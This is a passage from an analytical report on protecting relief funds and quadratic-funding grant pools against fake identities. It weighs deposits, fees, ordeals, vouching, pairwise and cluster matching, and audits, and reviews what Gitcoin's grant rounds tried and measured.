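There is some evidence that people come to trust such companions. In a small trial reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025), participants chatted for a week with strangers, some human and some run by a language model. They trusted the software more than the human operators, and 46% complied with a request from it, compared with 18% for the humans. The trial concerned romance scams, and people may be more careful about signing a statement for a relief fund than about doing a new friend a favour.

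A much lower success rate would probably be enough to make vouching a weak defence. If an AI persona could win a vouch for $50 on average, and each vouch admitted ten fakes, a fake that costs $20 to make would cost $25 in all. The example fund would then attract about 37,000 fakes, compared with 47,000 with no defence at all.

A fund can respond by asking vouchers to confirm that they met the claimant in person before the fund opened. A dishonest voucher can lie about this, but an honest one will notice if they have never met a friend of several months in person. Long-standing neighbours could easily meet this requirement, but a family that reached the town after the flood could not, and would need the interview instead.

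## Asking for deposits, fees or effort

Fining people who vouch for fake claimants works only if the fund can collect the fine. A fund can avoid this problem by taking a deposit from each claimant and returning it to those who turn out to be real. It can also charge a fee that it keeps, or require effort, such as filling in a long form or making a journey. All of these make faking a claimant harder or less profitable, but they also burden real applicants.

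### The deposit that makes a fake unprofitable

Suppose that each claimant pays a deposit D with the application. The fund keeps the deposit if its check exposes a fake and returns it otherwise, including to real people who pass and then lose the lottery. The check catches a share q of fakes, a grant is worth G, and a fake costs c to make. A fraudster collects G with probability 1 − q, loses D with probability q and spends c either way. Making a fake does not pay if

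(1 − q)G − qD − c ≤ 0,

so the deposit must be at least

D = ((1 − q)G − c) / q.

If every claimant who passes the check receives $500 and a fake costs $20 to make, the deposit at which a fraudster breaks even is about $33 when the check catches 90% of fakes and $460 when it catches half. With the $33 deposit, a fraudster who submits 1,000 fakes spends $20,000 making them, loses about $30,000 in deposits on the 900 that fail and collects $50,000 on the 100 that pass.

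| Share of fakes caught | Deposit needed if a fake costs $20 | Deposit needed if a fake costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | None | $9 |
| 90% | $33 | $54 |
| 50% | $460 | $498 |
| 20% | $1,900 | $1,995 |
| 0% | No deposit is enough | No deposit is enough |

A deposit makes detection a stronger deterrent but cannot replace it. Fraudsters lose only the deposits on fakes that the fund catches, so if it catches none, they get every deposit back along with the grants.

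However, if the check is good, a deposit still works when AI makes fakes very cheap. In the earlier calculation, a check that caught 98% of fakes kept them all out when they cost $10 each, but let 17,150 through when they cost $1. A deposit of about $10 would have made all of those fakes unprofitable.

The fund also needs to check before it pays. If it pays first and audits later, a fake that it catches has already collected $500, so the deposit has to be $500 larger. The deposit is then $533 if the audit catches 90% of fakes and $960 if it catches half.

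Forgeries that fraudsters can reuse also weaken a deposit. Suppose one document template in ten always passes and the others always fail. A fraudster who tries the templates one by one will lose about nine deposits and nine fakes, or $480, before finding the one that works. The first grant covers that loss, and every later claim with that template earns $480.

A fraudster may also pay with a stolen card. The fund loses the deposit when the bank reverses the charge, and if it has already refunded the deposit to a different account, it has laundered the stolen money. The fund should return each deposit only to the account it came from.

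Mazorra Roig and Della Penna allow for the case where a person's first identity is free and only extra ones cost money. Charging only for extra identities would spare honest people, but a fund that could tell which claims were a fraudster's extra ones would not need the charge, so everyone has to pay the deposit. Proof of Humanity requires each applicant to pay a deposit and have someone vouch for them. Gitcoin gives donors credit for locking up money when it scores how likely they are to be separate people.

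### What a deposit costs an honest applicant

A $33 deposit would lock up about $100,000 from the example fund's 3,000 real applicants while they waited. A $460 deposit would lock up $1,380,000, more than the $1,000,000 they are applying for. Because only 2,000 of them can win, a claim that passes is worth about $333 on average, which would lower the two deposits to about $15 and $293. Many people who have just lost their belongings in a flood still couldn't afford the larger one.

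Honest applicants also risk losing their deposit if they are wrongly refused. If the check wrongly refuses 5% of real people, honest applicants lose an average of $1.67 each on a $33 deposit. With a $460 deposit and the 20% failure rate that auditors estimated in California, the average loss is $92, but those refused lose the full $460 as well as the grant.

That risk is greatest for people with poor documents. A woman without a passport might put her chance of being refused and losing her $460 deposit at one in two, an expected loss of $230. If she passes, she has a two-in-three chance of receiving $500, so her expected gain is only about $167. She is therefore better off not applying, even though she is eligible and in need.

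Even a small deposit can exclude people who would certainly get it back, because they need the money before then. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016), a study of an Indonesian cash programme, considered whether the very poor might decline to apply because the costs come before the benefits. The study dropped this from its model after finding that it did not help to explain who applied. But applying there cost an average of $1.70, so the finding is weak evidence about somebody who has to find $33, or borrow $460 from a moneylender.

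A fund can reduce the losses to honest people by keeping deposits only when it has strong evidence of fraud, such as the same face appearing under two names. If it still refuses 90% of fakes but can prove fraud in only half of those cases, the deposit has to double to $67. Nearly all the real applicants it wrongly refused would get their money back, but more people would be unable to afford the deposit.

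The fund should not keep the forfeited money. If it did, it would gain $33 from each wrongful refusal and so have a reason to be careless about evidence.

### Sparing people who have no cash

A charity could lend claimants the deposit. If it lends to anybody who asks, fraudsters will borrow too, and the charity will lose the money whenever the fund catches a fake. With a $33 deposit and a 90% detection rate, each fake would again earn its maker $30 on average. The charity can lend safely only to people it knows, and then that knowledge protects the fund, much as a vouch would.

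If a fund takes the deposit out of the grant, claimants don't have to pay anything in advance. But this also means a fraudster loses no deposit when a fake identity fails the first check. The fraudster can lose the withheld money only if the fake passes that check and the fund later checks it again.

Paying in instalments extends this idea. Suppose the first check stops 90% of fakes, the fund pays $100 a month for five months, and a new check before each later payment catches half of the remaining fakes. A fake then collects about $19 on average, just less than the $20 it costs to make. If the fund paid everything at once, the average would be $50. Fakes that cost only $1 to make would still be profitable under instalments, which reduce a fraudster's gains without charging the fraudster anything.

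Instalments also hurt honest claimants. If each check wrongly refuses 5% of real people and a refusal ends the payments, a real claimant receives about $430 on average, instead of $475 with a single check. A family with a ruined kitchen has to wait four months for the full sum. The later checks also need new evidence. Gangs have allegedly kept ghost students enrolled for several semesters, so asking claimants each month whether they are still in need would stop very few fakes.

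People who vouch for claimants can put up the deposit instead of the claimants themselves. Because a fraudster can pose as a voucher, each claim needs its own deposit. Suppose the check catches half of all fakes, and a voucher can support four claimants with a single deposit of $460. Someone who vouches for four fakes will almost certainly lose the deposit but will still make about $490 on average. Requiring $460 for each claimant removes the profit.

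Having a charity put up deposits for its claimants works best when the charity is established and the identity check is accurate. If the check catches 90% of fabricated identities, a charity supporting 50 claimants would put up about $1,670. The charity would lose about $83 of that if the check wrongly refused 5% of its claimants. A gang that set up its own charity would face the same terms and make no profit. However, because its own money is at risk, an honest charity may prefer claimants with passports to those who most need someone to vouch for them.

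### Fees and computer puzzles

A non-refundable fee raises the cost of every fake, whether or not the fund catches it. With the same $500 grant and $20 fake, the fee needed to remove the expected profit from a fake is $30 if the check catches 90% of fakes, $230 if it catches half and $480 if there is no check. The fund can keep the fee without proving fraud. But an honest applicant pays the full $30, about eighteen times the average loss on a $33 deposit.

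Fees can go back into grants, and $30 from each of 3,000 real applicants would pay for 180 more. But this does not help people who cannot afford $30, and it moves money from real applicants who lose the lottery to the winners. Fraudsters would claim a hardship waiver for every fake identity, so the fund would have to base waivers on a record it can look up or on a partner's word.

A fee also makes a fund look like a scam, since scammers often ask for a small payment to release a large one. H-1B lottery entries dropped after the entry fee rose, but employers paid that fee, so the drop is a poor guide to how many people a fee would deter from applying for aid.

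A proof of work requires the applicant's computer to solve a puzzle that uses up processing time. Its main attraction is that it needs no cash and reveals nothing about the applicant, but it costs far too little to deter fraud. A laptop that draws 50 watts, with electricity at 16 cents a kilowatt-hour, would have to run for about five days to use $1 of power. Fraudsters can also rent faster machines, while some honest applicants have only an old phone.

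Shortening the puzzle makes it bearable for people with old phones, but also almost effortless for fraudsters. A puzzle that takes a few seconds will not deter anyone hoping for $500, though it can still help prevent a burst of junk submissions from overloading the website.

### When a burden sorts the needy from others

Economists had a different reason for asking applicants to make an effort. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that an ordeal that benefits nobody directly could still improve a welfare programme by deterring people who would gain little from the payment. Suppose a payment is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another. An ordeal that takes 11 units from either of them will keep the second person away and leave the first with 89.

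They also showed that a restriction can help the person it restricts. In their example, one worker earns twice as much per hour as the other, and the government sends money to anyone who earns no more than a ceiling. The better-paid worker could qualify by working less. If the ceiling is 4.375, which is what the poorer worker would choose to earn, the government can send 1.25 before the better-paid worker starts working less to qualify. If it lowers the ceiling to 3.6, he would have to give up more income to qualify, so the payment can rise to 1.575. The poorer worker ends up better off, although he would prefer to work more.

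Such restrictions succeed only if they burden impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for. That is plausible when the impostor is a well-paid worker who would lose a day's wages in a queue. But Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues noted in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier version of their Indonesian study, that the rich may lose more money by queuing while the poor may lose more wellbeing.

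*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) uses the same kind of model to show that a burden instead makes targeting worse if it is harder for people with lower earning ability. Its example is a burden that takes mental effort rather than time. A complicated form is hardest for people who read poorly, are in pain or have no quiet place to work, and they are often the people in greatest need.

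### Burdens that software can bear

AI makes this reversal much more likely, because a fraudster's software can fill in the form. According to GiveDirectly, the application for the Chicago pilot took a median of only 27 minutes. But applicants started 224,800 forms and left 22% of them unfinished, although some of these applicants may have been ineligible or have started again. GiveDirectly also notes that only half of Americans in deep poverty own a computer.

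Suppose the example fund has no check and adds questions that raise the cost of each fake by $6.23, which is what the most capable survey-answering agent described earlier cost to run. Simpler software would be cheaper. Under the entry formula, the number of fakes would fall from 47,000 to about 35,000. If the questions also made 22% of real applicants give up, real people would still receive only about 6% of the money, and the 660 who gave up would lose their chance of a grant.

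| Burden | What a fraudster needs to bear it | Needy people it is likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Long form or essay | Software | People who are ill, read slowly or share a phone |
| Weekly online check-in | Software | People whose phone service lapses |
| Long wait on the telephone | Software with a synthetic voice | People at work or short of call credit |
| Visit to a staffed office | A person for each visit, who may be arrested | People who are housebound, far away or caring for children |
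| Day of manual work | A day's wages for each claim | People who are old, disabled or already working |

The first three rows burden honest people and hardly affect a fraudster. The last two still burden a fraudster with every claim, but a visit alone is not enough, because a hired accomplice could return the next day under another name unless staff compared faces or fingerprints.

Giving aid in kind has a similar effect. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggested replacing part of a cash payment with something the intended recipients would have bought anyway, such as basic housing, which richer impostors value less. A fabricated claimant cannot use a hotel room, so if a fund paid for rooms directly, a thief would gain only what an accomplice could get by reselling them. The hotel would therefore need to check who was staying. This method suits urgent needs that most claimants share, but it is a poor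 way to replace lost tools or repay a debt.

### What burdens did to real applicants

Alatas and colleagues tested an effort requirement for aid applicants in 400 Indonesian villages. The government was expanding a programme that paid poor families about $130 a year for six years. In 200 randomly chosen villages, officials followed the usual procedure of listing poor households, visiting them and enrolling those who passed an asset test. In the other 200, households had to travel to a registration site, queue and take the same test there. Staff then visited most of those who passed to confirm their answers.

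The families who received money in the application villages were poorer, spending 21% less per person than recipients in the villages that used the usual procedure. Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% received benefits, compared with 7% under the usual procedure. Among the richer half, 1% did, compared with 2.5%. The researchers estimated that the same budget would have reduced poverty by 29% to 41% more with applications than under the usual procedure.

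Making registration more burdensome brought no further gain. The researchers randomly placed some registration sites about 1.6 kilometres farther away than others. At the closer sites, 15% more households applied, and they were no richer or poorer than applicants at the farther sites. Across both distances, only about 60% of the very poor applied.

The trip worked mainly because richer households expected to fail the asset test and stayed away. A household with median spending had only a 3.6% chance of passing. Like a deposit, this small burden was effective because applicants also faced a good check. To explain why so many people stayed at home, the researchers also had to include in their model a general reluctance to apply, worth about $8 on average. Software has no such reluctance, and a fraudster who can forge evidence does not expect to fail the test.

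Deshpande and Li found the opposite effect in the United States, where they studied 118 closures of Social Security offices. These offices help people apply for disability benefits but do not decide who is disabled. The study compared areas that had lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people approved fell by 16%. The closures therefore deterred a larger share of the people who would have qualified than of those who would not. The declines were largest among applicants with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings, and they lasted at least two years.

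Closing an office added a burden and also took away help with the paperwork. Congestion at the remaining offices accounted for 54% of the fall in applications and longer drives for only 4%, with the rest due to other burdens of switching offices. Under the government's own standard of disability, the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved, but they were a net benefit if only the most severely disabled people counted as deserving.

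In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) made it easier, rather than harder, to apply for food benefits. They randomly divided about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible but not enrolled into three groups. Within nine months, 6% of those who received no contact had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter and a reminder and 18% of those who also got help with the application by telephone.

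The people who enrolled because of the letters or help were less needy than those who would have enrolled anyway. Food benefits are larger for poorer households, and the average monthly payment was $146 in the group left alone, $115 in the letter group and $101 in the group with help. Judging from these averages, people who enrolled because of the help received about $80 a month. That fits the theory of ordeals, because the old burden had mostly kept out people with less to gain. But about 70% of letter recipients never called, and they looked needier than those who did.

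The three studies conflict on whether burdens sort people well, partly because they measured different burdens. Walking to a registration site takes time, which richer households value more highly, while disability paperwork takes skills that the neediest often lack. The comparisons also differ, since the alternative in the Indonesian study was an official list that missed many poor households, rather than a programme that was easy to join.

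None of the studies provides evidence that a longer form would help a relief fund. Making it harder to apply reduced the number of applicants in Indonesia and the United States, and it improved selection only when households that previously didn't have to apply were required to do so.

The ineligible applicants in these studies were real people with too much money or too little disability, and none of the researchers tried to count invented ones. The Indonesian procedure would have caught most invented households because staff went to the homes. A fund worried about fabricated identities needs a visit only to make a person appear, so any extra hardship serves no purpose. The fund can reduce that hardship by inviting only the claimants it has drawn, offering help with the paperwork at the same appointment, and sending staff to people who cannot travel. Long drives mattered little in the disability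 study partly because many applicants dealt with their offices by telephone. When a visit is compulsory, as it was in Indonesia, a fund needs counters near claimants' homes and enough staff to serve them.

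## Matching donations by quadratic funding when donors may be fake

The checks, deposits and visits described so far apply to people who ask for money. Fake donors give money instead, and they can give generously because it goes to a project that the fraudster controls.

### How the rule rewards broad support

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed quadratic funding for sponsors who want to pay for things a community shares but don't know which ones it values most. Members of the community give to the projects they like. If a project's donors give c₁, c₂, … cₙ, it receives

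F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

The sponsor pays the match, which is F minus the total of the gifts. If one donor gives $100, F is (√100)² = $100, so the match is zero. If a hundred donors give $1 each, F is (100 × √1)² = $10,000, so the sponsor pays $9,900.

The rule favours projects with many donors because people give too little to things they share. Suppose a flood wall protects 100 households, and every extra dollar spent on it is worth 5 cents to each of them. The dollar is worth $5 to them in total, but no household would give a dollar to get 5 cents back. Under quadratic funding, if all 100 households give equal amounts, one more cent from any of them raises the wall's funding by about $1, which is worth 5 cents to the household that gave it. Households therefore give more, and stop only when another dollar spent on the wall is worth 1 cent to each of them, or $1 in total. Spending beyond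 that point would cost more than it was worth.

The same holds when donors value a project differently. Donor i gives until the last dollar of funding is worth √cᵢ / (√c₁ + … + √cₙ) dollars to them. These fractions add up to 1, so the last dollar is worth $1 to the donors as a group.

The proof assumes that donors care only about their own benefit, that each extra dollar does less good than the one before, and that the sponsor can pay the full match the formula produces. It also assumes the sponsor can tell the donors apart, and fake donors violate this assumption.

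Few sponsors can pay the full match, which grows with the square of the number of donors (Pasquini 2020, *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*). A fund with a fixed pool usually pays the same fraction, α, of every match. Donors to a large project then stop giving when another dollar would still be worth 1/α dollars to the group, or $10 if α is 10%. Fake donors who draw matching money from the pool lower α for every project.

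### Splitting one gift among many accounts

Someone with a gift of C can divide it among k accounts. Each account gives C/k, so the project receives

F = (k × √(C/k))² = kC.

Suppose the example fund sets aside $10,000 to match gifts to local projects. A community kitchen has 100 real donors who give $1 each. An attacker owns the only other project and gives it $1 from each of 100 fake accounts. Under the formula, each project would get a match of $9,900, so the fund scales both matches down to $5,000. The attacker also gets the $100 back, because it went to their own project. Their only expense is the identities, so the attack is profitable if each identity that passes the fund's checks costs less than $50. At $50 or more, no number of fake accounts giving $1 each would be profitable.

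If each fake identity cost $20, the attacker would make the most money with about 180 accounts, taking 76% of the pool for a profit of about $4,050.

An attacker with more money needs far fewer accounts. If two accounts each give $44,550 to the attacker's project, the formula assigns it a match of $89,100, nine times the kitchen's, so the project receives $9,000 of the pool. The attacker also gets the $89,100 in donations back, so the attack is profitable if each fake identity costs less than $4,500, and few identity checks could make one that expensive.

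Buterin and colleagues warned that a fund that cannot control fraud would become a "money pump". In their example, the fund matches at a rate α of 10%, and one person poses as 20 donors who give x each, paying 20x and receiving 40x. They concluded that a fraudster needs more than 1/α accounts, or ten in this case. But that calculation leaves out the unmatched part of the gifts, 18x, which their rule also passes on to the project. The fraudster therefore receives 58x, and even two accounts are profitable if identities are free.

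### When the donors are real people

Collusion among real people has the same effect as fake accounts. If the attacker pays 100 neighbours $20 each to give $1 to the project, the bribes cost $2,000 and the match is $5,000. An identity check lets all the donors through because each is a separate person. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants*, an organiser's account of a 2021 round, says that projects that promised donors free digital tokens did better than others.

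Project owners can also trade support. Two owners with $100 each get no match if each funds only their own project. If both give $50 to each project, each project receives (√50 + √50)² = $200. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, prove a similar result for quadratic voting, where two verified voters who trade support each multiply their voting power by √2. Pasquini found signs of such trading in real rounds.

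Buterin and colleagues thought that large cartels would tend to fall apart. Suppose 100 members each give $1,000 at a matching rate of 10% and share the resulting $1,000,000 equally. Each makes a profit of $9,000. A member who secretly gives nothing still collects $9,801, which is $801 more profit. Every member therefore has a reason to cheat, unless the organiser can see who gave, as anyone can on a public blockchain, and pay only them.

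*Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* proposes a way to stop people from bribing donors, provided that the system's operator is honest. Donors send their choices in encrypted form, so they cannot prove to a briber what they chose. This does nothing against fake accounts, because a fraudster who controls all the accounts needs no proof from anyone else.

Friendship is harder to deal with. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that quadratic funding pays too much to a project if even one donor also cares about another person's benefit from it. In their example, two people value one project and one person values another, but that person has many friends who give out of kindness. As the number of friends grows, the whole pool goes to the second project. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, point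 out that this kind of coordination is mathematically indistinguishable from a planned fraud. Repairs aimed at either will therefore also affect honest communities.

### Discounting pairs of donors who give alike

The match also equals the sum of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) over all pairs of donors. The kitchen's 100 donors form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2 to the match.

Buterin, in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, proposes to multiply each pair's contribution by

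M / (M + T),

where T is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects that both donors support, and M is an amount that the fund sets so that the payments fit the pool. The more two donors give to the same projects, the less each shared dollar earns. However much they give, a pair can never bring in more than 2M, so k accounts can never take more than k(k − 1)M.

The table shows what the attacker would collect from the $10,000 pool. In the last row, the real donors are 100 neighbours who each give $1 to the same ten projects, and the attacker's project is the eleventh.

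| Attack | Plain quadratic funding | Pairwise matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 accounts give $1 each | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 100 accounts give very large sums | Almost $10,000 | Up to $6,190 |
| 2 accounts give $44,550 each | $9,000 | $199 |
| 100 accounts give $1 each, against ten projects with the same real donors | $909 | About $3,920 |

Pairwise matching nearly eliminates the attack that relies on money, but does nothing against 100 fakes who behave just like the kitchen's donors. In the last row, it raises the attacker's share from 9% to 39%. The neighbours look coordinated because they support the same ten projects, so the formula discounts their gifts heavily, whereas each pair of fakes shares only $1.

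Critics of the proposal raised the similar case of people who care about the climate and fund every climate project. Buterin agreed that the scheme treats strong shared preferences less favourably, but thought this was often desirable, because close-knit groups already have other ways to cooperate and need the subsidy less. That argument is reasonable for a wealthy association but weaker for a flooded street, where the neighbours may all support the same projects because they need the same things.

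Buterin also suggests giving a lower M to accounts with weaker proof of identity. This would reduce the match for the 100 fakes, but also for any neighbours without documents.

### Discounting donors from the same group

Connection-oriented cluster matching, which Miller and colleagues designed for the grants platform Gitcoin, compares groups of donors rather than pairs. Gitcoin treats everyone who gave to a particular project as a group. A donor's weight in each group is the share of their giving that went to that project. To calculate a project's match, the fund takes every pair of groups, g and h, and ignores anyone who belongs to both. It then computes

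match = sum over all g and h of √(G × H),

where G is the total that the remaining members of g gave to the project, with each gift multiplied by the donor's weight in g, and H is the same for h. The fund counts each pair of groups twice, once in each order, and then scales the matches to fit the pool. A project earns a match only if donors from different groups support it.

In the original example, the formula gives nothing to either project. The fake donors gave only to the attacker's project and the kitchen's donors gave only to the kitchen, so one of the two totals is always zero. Honest donors who support only one project look the same as fakes.

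Now suppose half of the kitchen's donors also give $1 to a library and the other half give $1 to a playground. The kitchen then has support from two separate groups, which earns it a $50 match before scaling. No other project earns any match, so the kitchen receives the whole $10,000 and the fakes get nothing.

However, an attacker who knows the formula can imitate this pattern with two accounts. Each gives $50 to the attacker's project. One also gives $50 to the library, and the other $50 to the playground. All four projects then earn the same match, so each receives $2,500. The attacker has given away $100, so the attack is profitable if each identity costs less than $1,200. In a larger round, the attacker would have to give away more but would not necessarily need more accounts.

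Miller and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier version, which grouped donors by the exact set of projects they supported. Fake donors could appear unrelated by adding small gifts to different projects, so the team dropped that version. They say cluster matching was not mainly meant to prevent fraud, although it does reduce some basic attacks.

Under plain quadratic funding, a group that doubles its gifts to a project it alone supports doubles the match. The first cluster formula took an additional square root of gifts from donors with links to the other group, and the team proved that the match would then grow only with the square root of what any group gave. In practice, Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that the formula discounted every gift this way, and all the projects received similar amounts. The current formula avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee the square-root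 limit.

Part of the evidence that the current formula improves the use of money comes from simulations of 25 donors in five groups who fund a single project. Cluster matching came closer to the best outcome than plain quadratic funding when donors cared about one another. But the simulated donors were all separate people, so the result is little evidence about fraud.

When neighbours all fund the same ten projects, cluster matching gives those projects even less than pairwise matching does. All ten groups of donors have the same members, so nobody remains after the formula removes the overlap, and no project receives a match. One manager of a Gitcoin round told Miller and colleagues that the formula penalised donors who had independently reached the same conclusions. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) advises against using cluster matching in tight-knit groups and warns that new projects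 may struggle. It suggests averaging the results with those of plain quadratic funding, but an equal average would also restore half of what fakes could take under the plain rule.

### Caps, minimum gifts and fees

A fund can cap the share of the pool that any project receives and give the excess to the other projects. With a cap of 20%, the attacker could take at most $2,000 through one project. But about 50 accounts giving $1 each would reach the cap, so the attack would still be profitable if each identity cost less than about $40. The cap would also cut the kitchen's match to $2,000, although its donors are real. An attacker with several projects could collect $2,000 for each, unless the fund checked who owned them.

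A minimum gift works even worse, because the attacker gets its gifts back and honest donors don't. Suppose the fund requires at least $10, and half of the kitchen's donors cannot afford it. The other 50 earn the kitchen a match of 50 × 49 × $10 = $24,500 before scaling, while the attacker's 100 accounts earn $99,000. The attacker takes about $8,000 of the pool and can now pay up to $80 for each identity without losing money.

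A minimum donation prevents a fraudster with thousands of accounts from giving a cent from each. Buterin and colleagues suggest a gentler version, in which very small gifts count at close to face value and the formula amplifies only larger ones. This version also reduces the influence of people who can give only a little.

The organiser of the 2021 round considered a fee that would rise with a project's total donations, for instance to 40% once they passed a threshold. A 40% fee on both kinds of attack would cost the attacker with 100 accounts only $40, but would cost the attacker with two accounts about $35,600 to win $9,000. It would also take 40% of the gifts to a popular honest project.

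### Audits with penalties

A fund can delay the match and investigate the donations before it pays. Suppose an audit exposes the attack with probability p, and the attacker then loses the match and pays a penalty P. With 100 accounts at a cost of c each, the attack is unprofitable if

(1 − p) × $5,000 − pP − 100c ≤ 0.

If the audit exposes one attack in five, the penalty must be at least $10,000 when an identity costs $20, and at least $19,500 when it costs $1. Penalties are easier to enforce here than against people who vouch for fakes, because all the stolen money goes to one project. If the fund verifies the project's owner before the round, it knows whom to pursue.

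Buterin and colleagues would start by auditing small groups that give large sums and receive large matches. These audits would catch the attack with two accounts but miss 100 accounts giving $1 each. They would also burden an honest project that a few relatives fund generously.

If a fund disqualifies any project with fake donors, anyone could sabotage a rival by sending it donations from obviously fake accounts. It is safer to remove only the suspicious donations before calculating the match. Removing most of the fakes is very effective because the match depends on pairs of donors. If the fund removes 90 of the 100 fakes, the remaining ten form only 45 pairs, and the attacker's share of the pool drops from $5,000 to about $90.

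The attacker could make up for this by giving $110 from each account, which would restore the $5,000. But if the fund also uses pairwise matching, the ten remaining accounts can take at most about $950, however much they give. Checks limit the number of accounts and pairwise matching limits how much each pair of accounts can earn, so the two work much better together than separately. Removing donations can also hurt honest projects. If the fund wrongly removed 20 of the kitchen's 100 donors, the kitchen's match before scaling would fall by 36%.

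### What theorists have proved

If fake identities cost nothing to create, no matching rule based only on a list of gifts can both reward broad support and resist fake donors. If 100 gifts of $1 bring a project more than one gift of $100, someone with $100 and 100 accounts can get the project the larger amount. To remove this incentive, the rule would have to pay at least as much for a single gift as for the same sum split among many donors.

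Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove a related result for online votes in which a voter's influence depends on how much money their account holds. Under quadratic voting, an account with $10,000 has √10,000 = 100 votes. If each extra account costs $1 to set up and use, the owner gets the most votes by spending $5,000 on 5,000 accounts and putting the other $5,000 into them, $1 in each, for a total of 5,000 votes. In general, someone with a sum a who pays s per account can cast up to a/(2√s) votes. Raising the cost from $1 to $4 halves the number of votes, but someone with twice the money still gets twice as many. The same happens under every voting rule based only on balances, with or without a minimum balance. A fee that rose with the number of accounts a person owned could prevent this, but the system would need to know which accounts belonged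 to the same person.

The most encouraging theorem is the earlier one about the Shapley value mechanism. Under this rule, everyone says how much access to a shared good is worth to them, and the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost gets access. Mazorra shows how false names can change the outcome. Suppose a park costs $120, and access is worth $130 to Ana and $35 to each of her two neighbours. A three-way split would cost $40 each, which is too much for the neighbours, so Ana pays the full $120 and they stay out. If Ana instead enters two names that each offer $30, the cost is split four ways at $30 each. She pays $60 in total, and her neighbours get in too.

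Ana's false name benefits everyone, and in general false names do not worsen the mechanism's worst case. Mazorra adds the cost of the good to the value lost by people who are left out, and compares this total with the lowest possible. With 100 participants, the Shapley mechanism's total is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, times the lowest. For any Sybil-proof mechanism that covers its costs and meets some ordinary conditions, the total can reach at least 50.5 times the lowest. In 2023, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna had left open how well a Sybil-proof mechanism could do.

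This reassurance does not extend to quadratic funding, where a fake donor brings in a sponsor's money. In the park example, the participants pay the whole cost, and a second name gives Ana no extra use of the park. For goods that also benefit people who don't pay, such as a flood wall, Mazorra shows that truthful mechanisms without outside money perform very badly in the worst case, even if nobody uses a false name.

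Some recent positive results avoid the problem in other ways. The escrow-backed auction that Zhang and colleagues studied sells to individual buyers and does not fund shared goods. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for letting the public help govern AI agents, combines quadratic funding with pledges that take effect only if they reach a target, but it relies on a separate system to keep out fake participants. Buterin's limit of k(k − 1)M on what k accounts can take remains the clearest guarantee for the repairs described here, but a fund still needs identity checks to limit the number of accounts.

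## What Gitcoin's grant rounds tried and measured

Gitcoin has tried many of these defences with real money. It began running quadratic funding rounds in 2019, mostly for open-source software connected with Ethereum, the public blockchain its donors use to pay. Companies and foundations supply the matching pool, reviewers vet the projects, and anyone with an account can donate for about two weeks. The first round paid out $44,000, according to Gitcoin (2022), and the ninth, in March 2021, paid out about $1.9 million, including donations and matching money.

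Gitcoin's grant rounds are the best-documented case of quadratic funding under attack, because the payments are public. Anyone can look up which account gave how much to which project, and for recent rounds can rerun Gitcoin's code. But the ledger doesn't show who owns each account, and one person may own hundreds. *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* (Gitcoin's twentieth round), written by joel_m and umarkhaneth under their forum names, points out that nobody has a list of confirmed humans and fakes to check the results against. Gitcoin's counts of fakes are therefore estimates or judgements.

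### Phone checks and trust bonuses

In the sixth round, in 2020, 1,526 donors gave about $228,000 and the matching pool added $175,000. Donors could choose to confirm a phone number by text message. Buterin observed in *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective* (2020) that the collusion Gitcoin caught came mostly from accounts that had verified only a profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This is weak evidence that phone checks stop cheats, because cheats had no reason to take an optional check. Some cheats funded many accounts from a single address without trying to hide it.

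Gitcoin then began to reward donors for proving who they were. By the ninth round, donors could link a phone number, Google and Twitter accounts, or an entry in the BrightID or Idena registers. Gitcoin explained in *Quadratic Funding is under Sybil attack* that, from the tenth round, a donor who linked nothing counted at 50% in the matching calculation, and one who linked enough counted at up to 150%. A fraudster could offset the lower weight by using more unverified accounts.

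The bonus also gave fraudsters more reason than honest donors to spend time linking accounts, because the slightly larger match went to their own projects rather than somebody else's. When Gitcoin compared its defences after the fourteenth round, in 2022, it found that most users had not gathered proof in advance and that many fake accounts had higher trust scores than real users.

### Software that flags donors, and people who check it

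After the sixth round, Gitcoin hired the engineering firm BlockScience to look for fake accounts in the donation data. Gitcoin's *A Community Based Roadmap for Sybil Detection Across Web 3* (2022) describes how the firm trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on accounts that human reviewers had labelled. The signs of a fake included near-identical usernames and shared internet addresses.

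By the twelfth round, in December 2021, Gitcoin combined three kinds of evidence. If a reviewer had examined an account and was confident, the reviewer's verdict stood. Otherwise, Gitcoin applied a fixed rule if one fitted, and the program's score if none did. It then "squelched" the suspicious accounts, so projects kept the donations from those accounts but received no matching funds for them.

Human reviewers could catch what the program missed. One who read Chinese noticed that the Chinese text on an account's GitHub profile was gibberish, which a reviewer who didn't read Chinese might have accepted as real. But reviews cost $1 each at the cheapest (3,000 for $3,000) and more than $4 each in one round, so people could examine only a sample.

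### The subsidy for honest projects

In the ninth round the software flagged 1,995 of about 11,500 donors (1,486 according to a later Gitcoin report), far more than the reviewers could check. Gitcoin did not want to punish projects on that evidence, so it calculated every project's match twice, with and without the flagged donations, and paid the higher amount. Gitcoin called the extra cost, $33,014 on top of a $500,000 pool, the "fraud tax".

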